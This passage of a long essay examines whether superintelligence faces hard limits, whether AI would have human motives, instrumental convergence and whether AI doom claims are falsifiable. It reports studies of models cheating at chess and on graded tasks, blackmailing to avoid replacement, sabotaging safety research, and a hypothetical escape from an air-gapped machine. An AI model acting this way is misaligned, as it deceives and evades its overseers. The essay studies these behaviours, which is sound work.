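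A proof is much stronger. There are 120 ways to order five books by weight, and six weighings of one book against another can have at most 2⁶ = 64 sets of results, so no superintelligence could always put the books in order with six such weighings. It could, however, use a scale that gives the weight in grams. When someone says that a superintelligence could never do something, we should therefore ask whether the limit is proved, and whether the task has to be done in the way the proof assumes. "It would require P = NP" is an argument from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is better supported than ETH was. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of the results that OpenAI released in early October brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

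### Ceilings in games

Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play at checkers (draughts) or chess grows exponentially as the board gets larger. But people play on a board of 64 squares, where the question is how close anyone has come to perfect play.

Programs have achieved perfect play in checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They had first worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Then they searched forward from the opening until every line they needed reached one of those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations, because proving that a player can draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Their program can't lose, so even a superintelligence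 could do no better than draw against it.

Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, and complete tables cover only those with up to seven pieces, so researchers have to estimate how strong a perfect player would be. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used a chess program to measure how much players of different ratings lose through inaccurate moves. They fitted a straight line to the results and extended it to a player who makes no errors, which gave a rating of 3571. Stockfish, rated 3545, would score about 46 per cent against such a player. But the program that judged the moves made errors too, and some lists now rate Stockfish above 3600, so the estimate is probably too low.

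Draws give another clue. Strong programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that the main computer championship makes them start from lopsided openings. If Stockfish lost to a perfect player once in 50 games and drew the rest, it would score 49 per cent, and the standard formula would put it only

400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49) ≈ 7 points

below perfection. Nobody knows whether it would do that well. Programs that draw with each other may share weaknesses that a better player could exploit.

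By 2022 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human, but researchers trained another program to look for its weaknesses and found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. A program can be far better than humans and still have a lot of room to improve, and comparing it with humans or similar programs may not reveal how much.

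### Would any of these limits prevent a cure for ageing?

As Genewein and colleagues concede, their list of fundamental limits rarely settles whether a particular feat is possible. Going through its six groups with ageing in mind shows why:

| Limit | What it covers | Does it rule out a cure for ageing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental physics | Speed of light, energy per erased bit, maximum speed and storage | No. Cells already repair themselves, and the computing limits are remote. |
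| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough | No, but trials could take years. |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that are impossible or too costly to make | Unknown. Some damage may be beyond repair. |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement | Unknown. It depends on how much detail a treatment needs. |
| Complexity | Problems that take too long to solve exactly | Probably not. A treatment only has to work, not be the best possible. |
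| Logic | Undecidable statements and programs | No known connection. |

Biology gives better evidence about ageing than any of these limits. In the laboratory, the death rate of hydras, small freshwater animals, doesn't rise with age, so ageing isn't an unavoidable result of being alive. But a hydra constantly replaces almost all its cells, and a person who replaced her brain cells this way might lose her memories.

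## Why are imagined superintelligences given human motives, and when is that justified?

A superintelligence that could cure ageing might not want to. Physics and mathematics limit what a mind can do, but we can infer almost nothing from them about what it wants. People who speculate about superintelligences often assume human motives, imagining a machine that resents its makers, craves power or pities the dead. Attributing human traits to something is anthropomorphism when there is no evidence for them, but could be reasonable when there is. Some evidence has begun to come from AI systems that learn from human writing.

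### How people predict other minds

If a man finds out that his neighbour poisoned his dog, you can guess how he will react without knowing any neuroscience, by imagining how you would feel in his place. This works because his brain contains much the same machinery as yours. Yudkowsky calls it "empathic inference" in an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives an evolutionary reason why people have similar emotions. If an emotion needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each gene independently of the others, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or one in 1,024, would have the whole set. Natural selection can't build complicated machinery out of parts that so rarely occur together, so the parts have to become nearly universal first. People in every known culture feel anger, fear and disgust.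 Because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, imagining themselves in its place was a good way to predict what it would do.

Attributing human motives to another mind fails when that mind works differently. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky doubts that the illustrators had thought about what giant insects find attractive. The illustrators found the women attractive and treated this as a fact about the women that any creature would notice. Even advanced insects, if they liked hard shells, would have no reason to re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. Claiming that they would assumes they already have a human preference about what to like. The same objection applies to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share some human ideal.

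People make this kind of mistake even when they know better. In a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people agreed that God could attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories in which God saved someone from drowning, they described God as in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake, though less often. The experiment was about attention and location, so it supports Yudkowsky's point about motives only by analogy.

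An AI's motives could be less like ours than any insect's. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

### Tyrants and sages

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accuses people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped human brains, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He finds it telling that hardly anyone imagines AI developing "along female lines", able to solve any problem but with no desire to rule. He meant this partly as a jibe, but modelling a machine on women would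 also be projecting human psychology onto it.

Some of the people Pinker criticises agree with him that it is a mistake to project human motives onto AI. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for unpaid work. They expect AI to kill everyone, but out of indifference. They also point out a contradiction in *The Matrix*, in which machines that supposedly have no feelings are disgusted by human emotion.

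Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself. A young player who lost these motives would soon stop improving, but Deep Blue did not need them because it found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A machine can therefore do what a person does without having the person's motives.

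People who predict kind superintelligences often make the same mistake. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or a love of contemplation. Plans for future minds to resurrect everyone who ever lived assume that those minds will want to. Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* describes a habit of crediting AI with "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves. This includes super-mercy as well as super-ambition.

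Any capable mind has to learn, but If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* argues that it could do so without enjoying discovery. Even curiosity, which looks like the safest human motive to attribute, may therefore be absent. An AI could instead calculate what information is worth. Suppose it wants only iron and must choose between two mines, one with 100 tonnes and one with none. Picking blindly would get it 50 tonnes on average, while a survey would guarantee it 100, so the survey is worth up to 50 tonnes. The AI would have reason to do the survey even without any curiosity. By the same calculation, a fact that would never change its decisions is worth nothing. For most goals, what a particular woman was thinking one afternoon in 1800 is probably such a fact, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would take any interest in its makers' ancestors.

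### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom offers two theses to replace guesswork of this kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind could have almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A satnav finds the quickest route to a hospital as easily as to a bank the driver plans to rob, and Bostrom thinks much better planners could also work equally well toward very different goals.

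Bostrom's thesis can be defended against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and then want it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and not care. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a stronger desire might override them, or an excellent planner might lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires.

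Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the general sense, a superintelligent machine would surpass humans at everything, including reflecting on which goals are worth having, so it might drop a silly goal. This is a fair objection to arguments that switch between the two senses. But a machine could be good at ethical reasoning and still not act on it, just as a historian can explain exactly what a religion demands of its followers without feeling any obligation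 to obey.

The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that a superintelligence would have bizarre goals, because nobody chooses its goals at random. Bostrom himself lists other grounds for predicting an AI's goals, including what the designers intended and, for an AI copied from a human brain, what that human wanted.

### The chess robot that won't switch off

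His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. The idea owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro imagines a robot that wants only to play good chess. It resists being switched off, because then it could play no more chess. It tries to acquire computers and energy because these would help it play better. It improves its own software, and it protects its goal, since a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro compares the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, but his argument does not rely on human emotions.

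Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom considers misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people, whatever else they want, file tax returns to stay out of trouble rather than because they feel an urge to file them.

Instrumental convergence is the usual reply to Pinker. He is right that a machine need not want power for its own sake, but it might still seek power because power is useful for other goals. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* was surprised that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with the idea.

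Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its designers let it search. However much computing power it has, it will never consider hiding its off switch, because that isn't a chess move. This is true of programs like Stockfish, but not of AI systems that can operate a computer. In early 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the machine running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of games, for example by rewriting the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

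### How strong is convergence?

A simple model shows why many researchers expect convergence. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to stay switched on. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it wants to stay on is 9/10.

But the answer depends on how we count. If we count the nine outcomes where the AI stays on as one, there are only two outcomes and the chance falls to 1/2. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes more care over this in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, including desires about what she does along the way. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If she could either keep calculating digits of pi or take a break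 to seize the world's resources, she might prefer to keep calculating.

Gallow finds weak tendencies when Sia chooses among three or more acts or makes a series of choices. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration, she picks the most predictable of three acts 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent. She also leans towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards acts that give her more choices later. Having more choices does not necessarily mean surviving or gaining power. For example, an AI that can choose among ten successors before it shuts down has more choices than one that survives in a locked room.

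Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fears only weakly. They aren't entirely reassuring, though, because a 50% chance that Sia would rather seize the world's resources would still be alarming. His result depends on the assumption that Sia's desires are random, which he grants for the sake of argument. He notes that if Sia's makers train her for a task, we might expect her to want to do it.

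Gallow also argues that even if resources would be useful to a superintelligence, it might not be rational for it to pursue them. Many people would benefit from being billionaires, but most don't try to become one, because trying takes years and usually fails. Some reply that the pursuit would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He suspects that people who find the reply obvious are projecting human desires onto the superintelligence.

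Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to say that acquiring resources "promotes" a goal. On the account he favours, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. If G is the goal, acquiring resources promotes it when

P(G | acquires resources) > P(G | does something else).

Suppose an AI must calculate a million digits of pi by noon. If it starts now, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. If it takes over a data centre first, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, because it may run late. If it does nothing, it fails. Taking over the data centre promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with starting now. Sharadin therefore considers Bostrom's premise incomplete until someone specifies the alternative being compared.

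These criticisms are strongest when the AI's goal is modest. If it wants as many digits as possible, with no deadline, taking over the data centre first could easily produce more than starting work immediately. Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources for ever, because it could always use them to recheck the count. But he adds that this is true only if the extra checks don't sacrifice anything the AI cares about.

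David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that proving agents tend to keep their options open doesn't establish that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. A company's preference for keeping some cash in reserve, for example, doesn't show that it would steal to get more.

Even the tendency to protect one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to it. While the agent has the goal, it can act on it, and afterwards it has no goal to fail. However, the agent also has to decide beforehand whether to allow the change. A woman who wants to finish a novel has a good reason today to refuse an injection that would remove the wish, even though she wouldn't miss it tomorrow.

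If an agent has a large, open-ended goal and easy ways of gaining resources, it has reasons to gain them, whether or not it has anything like human ambition. So we still need to find out whether training gives AI systems goals like that.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk combines a human-looking motive with an instrumental argument. In July 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous.

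In popular retellings of Roko's basilisk, the superintelligence sounds like a jealous god. This is anthropomorphism, because nothing about intelligence implies jealousy. Roko's original version was more interesting because his superintelligence was benevolent. It would want to have been built sooner so that it could save more lives, and the fear of punishment would make people work harder to build it.

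However, by the time it can punish anyone, it already exists, and hurting people can't make it exist any sooner. The punishment makes sense only as the fulfilment of a threat, and such threats can be rational. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might give itself a real desire for retribution and show this to its rivals to deter them from harming it. This works because the rivals can inspect the desire before they act, but nobody in 2010 could inspect a mind that didn't exist.

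Let p₁ be the probability that someone helps if the superintelligence is in fact going to punish those who don't, and p₀ the probability if it isn't. Let B be the value of her help and C the cost of carrying out the punishment. The threat is worthwhile only if

(p₁ − p₀) × B > C.

Someone who can't tell what the machine will do behaves the same way in both cases. Then p₁ = p₀, so the left side is zero and the punishment is a waste.

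Roko's defenders appeal to decision theories in which an agent should choose as though its choice also determined every accurate prediction of that choice. If people in 2010 could have predicted the machine's choice accurately, p₁ would be greater than p₀. But they would have had to predict the decisions of a mind far beyond their own with almost no information about it. They could also have resolved to ignore all such threats, which would make p₁ and p₀ equal again. And they had no more reason to expect this machine than one that punishes people who did help. Even without these problems, the machine would still have to find out who had done what from whatever evidence survived.

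### What do today's models want?

Bostrom allowed that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models might instead pick up human motives by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers have begun to test whether they do.

One approach is to ask models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, had models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The larger models chose more consistently. They rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so a single scale of values described their choices well. Nobody had intended some of these values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Other researchers soon showed that results like this can depend heavily on the format of the question, including whether it offers a neutral answer. A model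 that chooses consistently between written descriptions also may not act on the same values when it carries out a task.

Another approach is to put models in situations where a human motive would show. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at an imaginary company. The assistant learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left few other options. Omohundro's argument predicts something like this, because a model can't pursue its goal once it has been replaced. But many models also resorted to blackmail when they learned that the replacement would pursue the same goal. Instrumental reasoning can't easily explain that, but imitation of human stories might, since so many of their characters fight to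 stay alive.

Research on personas, the characters a model can play, suggests how such behaviour arises. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train models to be. The same pattern existed before that training, when the assistant-like end of this scale lay close to human roles such as therapist and consultant. Keeping the activity within the assistant's normal range cut harmful answers to manipulative prompts by about half.

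Training can also push a model towards a worse character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. Another copy, trained on the same code but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, stayed harmless, so the code itself wasn't responsible. The first model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly write insecure code, and human writing contains plenty of evidence about what else such a character would do.

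### Cheating

After learning to predict text, modern models also learn from rewards, practising tasks while a program or another model grades the results. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that this rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he contrasted reducing reported crimes with preventing crime.

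Models do game the grading. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks but 30 per cent on another, in which it could see how the grading worked. In one task, where it was supposed to make a program run faster, it tampered with the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood the request.

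Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks in training, it also began to behave badly in other ways. It tried to sabotage AI safety research 12 per cent of the time when asked to help with it. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated as much as before, but the other bad behaviour fell by at least 75 per cent. The model seems to have generalised in line with the ordinary human view that cheating with permission doesn't make someone a bad person.

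### Human or alien?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) uses evidence of this kind against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives AIs strange preferences that only partly coincide with helpfulness. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as support, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six kinds are recognisably human, since Hitler was a human being and people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other all the time.

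They are right that the list doesn't show alien motives, but it isn't good evidence of human ones either. A system with human motives would sometimes act like this, and so would a system with quite different motives that had learned to imitate people. If both are about equally likely to produce the behaviour, observing it does little to show which kind of system we have. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about good behaviour. A model trained over and over to sound friendly will sound friendly, whatever is going on inside it.

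Barnett and colleagues reply that we could cast the same doubt on anyone. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we don't believe that without specific evidence. However, we already have very good evidence that a coworker's brain works like ours, and whether the same is true of an AI is the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument about training, which they compare to evolution. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce and produced creatures that use contraception. But evolution can adjust only genes, and genes contain nothing that a person learns in her lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, which makes it more like upbringing. If you raise a child where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, she will very probably think so too. This is a reason to expect models to resemble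 what they learn from. But they also learn from being rewarded for cheating that graders fail to catch, so they may not resemble what their makers had in mind.

The experiments with controls are more informative than either side's list. They trained models to write insecure code or to cheat, and varied only the code's stated purpose or whether cheating was permitted. The models practised the same behaviour in each case, but their later behaviour changed in line with what that practice would imply about a person. This is evidence that present models generalise partly through human ideas of character, though it does not establish that they have the feelings that go with those characters.

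Human motives would not make a superintelligence safe either. A reader of Barnett and colleagues calls the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

### When would a human motive be a fair conclusion?

A researcher who suspects that a model is vengeful could let it harm another agent by doing worse at its own task, and vary whether that agent had wronged it first. The harm would have to be secret and final, so that it couldn't deter anyone. Some versions of the test would also need to look unlike a revenge story, since the model might only be continuing a familiar plot. If the model still did worse at its task in order to harm agents that had wronged it, and spared the others, revenge would explain its behavior better than strategy or imitation. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also found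 the activity in its network that tracked the grievance, and could stop the harm by suppressing it. Calling the model vengeful would then no longer be anthropomorphism, whether or not it felt anything.

The conclusion would apply to the model she tested. Betley and colleagues changed a model's character with 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with everything it had already learned, but a far more capable system would probably go through much more training than that. If most of that training consisted of practising tasks for rewards, human writing might have less and less influence on its motives. Bostrom warns that even a mind copied from a human brain could lose its original values as its owners enhanced it.

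Greater ability also creates choices that no earlier test covered. A taste for sugar served our ancestors well when the sweetest food they could find was fruit. Only when sweets became widely available was it clear that the taste was for sugar rather than nourishment. A model whose goal is for people to be well and one whose goal is for people to say they are well would give much the same answers in a chat window, but they might act very differently if they could alter what people say. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a related point about ability in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, which would make success on one kind of task a poor guide to performance on others.

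Bostrom thinks arguments from instrumental convergence become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. Arguments that an AI inherits its motives from humans probably become less useful, since they rely on a resemblance to humans that further training can reduce.

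## Can claims about a superintelligence be tested?

If further training can change a model's motives, experiments on today's models can't settle what a superintelligence would want, and nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on. Claims about what it could do are just as hard to check. Suppose someone doubts that a superintelligence could escape from a computer with no internet connection, and a believer replies that it would talk its guard into helping. If nobody is allowed to talk to it, the believer says it would signal by varying how much power the computer draws. If engineers filter the power supply, the believer says it would find some other way, because it is so much smarter than they are. An engineer could check the first two replies, but nobody can check the third, which the believer could have given to any obstacle.

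The third reply has some merit. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't have recognised it as a way of cooling a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody knew then. So if we can't think of a way round an obstacle, that is only weak evidence that no way exists.

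But suppose he had also seen a design for a perpetual motion machine. He would have had no way to tell which of the two could work, and "someone smarter would find a way" supports both equally, even though air conditioners now cool millions of homes and perpetual motion is impossible. The argument gives us a reason to think that an obstacle might be overcome, but no reason to think that this particular one can be.

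### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued from the 1930s onwards that falsifiability distinguishes science from other kinds of belief. One of his targets was the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. By Adler's account, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child needed to prove to himself that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper objected that Adler could explain whatever anyone did, so nothing anyone did could show that he was wrong. Popper didn't think that all unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless, only that observation couldn't test them.

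People can usually rescue a theory from an observation that contradicts it by adding an assumption. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists do this all the time and are often right to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

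For Lakatos, a good change to save a theory from contrary evidence must predict something new that people can look for, and some of these predictions must succeed. The suggestion that an AI would signal through its power supply at least gives engineers something to measure, unlike the claim that "it would find some other way."

A simple calculation shows what vagueness costs. Ten horses run a race. One tipster gives each horse a 10 per cent chance. Another gives 70 per cent to a horse called Comet and divides the other 30 per cent equally among the remaining nine. If Comet wins, the likelihood ratio is

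0.7 / 0.1 = 7,

so anyone who trusted the two tipsters equally should now favour the second by seven to one. If the same thing happens in three races, the odds are 7³ = 343 to one. The first tipster never ruled anything out, and the evidence still counts heavily against him.

The first tipster won't necessarily lose, though. If any other horse wins, the odds shift in his favour by a factor of three, because he gave that horse 10 per cent and his rival gave it only 3.3. If the horses really are evenly matched, this happens nine times out of ten. Being vague is a mistake only when someone could have known more. But "it would find a way" is worse off than the first tipster's forecast because it comes with no probabilities, and until someone supplies them, no outcome can count for or against it.

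### Deleting the word "intelligence"

*The Futility of Intelligence* (XiXiDu, 2012), a LessWrong post, proposes testing claims about what an AI will do by deleting the word "intelligence" or replacing it with "magic". For example, "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world" becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology and take over the world", and we know no less than before. If the version with "magic" fits exactly the same set of outcomes as the original, then "intelligence" was only a name for the part that nobody could explain. Yudkowsky had said much the same about the word "emergence" in an essay, which the post uses against him.

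A reader replied that "the cheetah will win because it is fast" is a good explanation. It rules out other reasons why a cheetah might win, such as a head start or lazy opponents. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. Both explanations are informative even without a description of the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain cells.

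This is a good reply, because replacing "intelligent" with "magical" changes what we would expect of the general. A magical general might win by summoning a storm, while an intelligent one would do worse without maps and scouts. We would also expect the intelligent one to be good at war games. However, the reply works because we know roughly what generals can do and what else wins battles. With nanotechnology, it is unclear whether the thing can be built and what building it would take, and calling the builder intelligent doesn't answer either question. XiXiDu's test is therefore too harsh on the word "intelligence" in general, but it is a fair criticism of many claims that use it.

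Another reader asked how we would tell intelligence from luck. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row. Luck alone would do this one time in 16. The first reader answered that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, the chance that he is skilled is 93 per cent. (It is 16/17, or 94 per cent, if a skilled general always wins.) But that starting point is generous. If only one general in a hundred is so skilled, the odds after four wins are

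(1/99) × 16 = 16/99,

which is a probability of about 14 per cent. Investment companies exploit the same effect. They start many funds, quietly close the failures and advertise the survivors. Of 64 funds that each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about four will beat it four years running.

The second reader also described what evidence of a superintelligence might look like. Someone trying to thwart one might trip over a rock at the crucial moment. "It planned that" would explain any accident. But covering the countryside with trick rocks would be wasteful, so the reader expects a real superintelligence to have placed only a handful, in the right spots. It should also be able to explain why it chose those spots, and the explanation should hold up when checked, even if checking takes three months. An accident would be very unlikely to come with an explanation that survived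 that checking.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. They ask what it predicts about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, since they agree it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence itself. If the theory predicts nothing about those earlier systems, it is, in their words, "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that the theory had been compatible with both all along.

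They also compare the theory with theology, by which they mean more than that it is wrong. Belief in a flat Earth is wrong, but they wouldn't call it theological, because it starts from observations that people have misinterpreted. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, theorise about idealised, ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, and rely on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning. Their theory also has a day of judgement, after which humanity has either got the AI's goals right or is dead.

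The resemblance is real, but Barnett and colleagues weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. They also argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone, though this is what the theory "would most naturally predict". If the theory does predict this, then the rarity of such cases is evidence against it, and the theory is falsifiable. They are more convincing when they criticize how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to surprises. In Lakatos's terms, the criticism is that the two keep rescuing the theory without predicting anything new.

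Some readers of Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for empirical evidence. One argued that much of the case for AI risk is logical, and that if certain risks follow from the nature of a future system, a lack of empirical evidence doesn't refute the argument. Engineers can calculate that 200 tonnes would bring down a bridge that has never carried more than 50, but their calculation depends on accurate test data for the steel. A logical argument about superintelligence likewise needs evidence for its premises, such as the claim that training gives AI systems large, open-ended goals.

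The same reader argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, applies this to the absence of takeover attempts so far. No present model could take over or survive without people, so a model with the goal of taking over would gain nothing by trying. Suppose that for this reason the pessimists' theory gives a 99 per cent chance of a year with no attempted takeover, and the optimists' theory gives 99.9 per cent. The likelihood ratio after such a year is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the year is almost no evidence for the optimists' theory over the pessimists'.

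The claim that present behaviour reveals almost nothing about a superintelligence defends the theory against the lack of such behaviour so far, but it is not evidence for the theory. Anyone who makes this claim needs other grounds for confidence, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses a great deal of confidence.

The disagreement is partly about how suddenly AIs will become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers must succeed on the first try, because lessons from AIs too weak to kill us may not carry over to one that can. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through this range too, and that people will be able to see what goes wrong and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to young dragons,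 which will burn their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that there is no data on dragons to support the comparison.

S.K. replies with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step and still fails to notice that one version's goals have gone wrong, because researchers can't read its reasoning. A story can't show that this will happen, but it does suggest something researchers can check before anyone builds a superintelligence, which is whether models reason in plain English that reflects what they are really doing. According to S.K., *AI 2027* accepts that bad goals would be much easier to notice if the AIs still reasoned that way.

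Yudkowsky (2024) answered the general charge in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, before Barnett and colleagues made it. He imagines a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has got back 144 per cent of it. The salesman says it is pure observation that the next investors will get the same return. He calls the suspicion of fraud an unfalsifiable theory because the sceptic won't say when the scheme will collapse. Yudkowsky replies that "he is honest" is as much a theory about hidden facts as "he is cheating", and both theories fit the payments so far.

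He adds that a belief needs more than being easy to falsify. If a coin is fair, one toss has an even chance of disproving the claim that it always lands heads, while no toss can disprove the claim that a coin is fair. That is no reason to assume that every coin always lands heads. He is right, though enough tosses would still settle whether the coin is fair or always lands heads. Ten heads in a row give a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to one in favor of a coin that always lands heads over a fair one.

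The parable is a good reason not to treat an AI's friendly behaviour as proof of friendly motives. But we know a lot about Ponzi schemes from earlier ones, and an auditor can detect one before it collapses by checking where the money comes from. The analyst Harry Markopolos began warning American regulators about Bernard Madoff in 2000, eight years before Madoff's scheme collapsed. He argued, among other things, that the market didn't contain enough options for the trades Madoff said he was making. He couldn't predict when the scheme would collapse, but he had specific evidence that others could check. People who suspect AI systems of hidden motives need similar evidence.

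### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned him down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge would have had to be as intelligent as his character to know what the character would think of.

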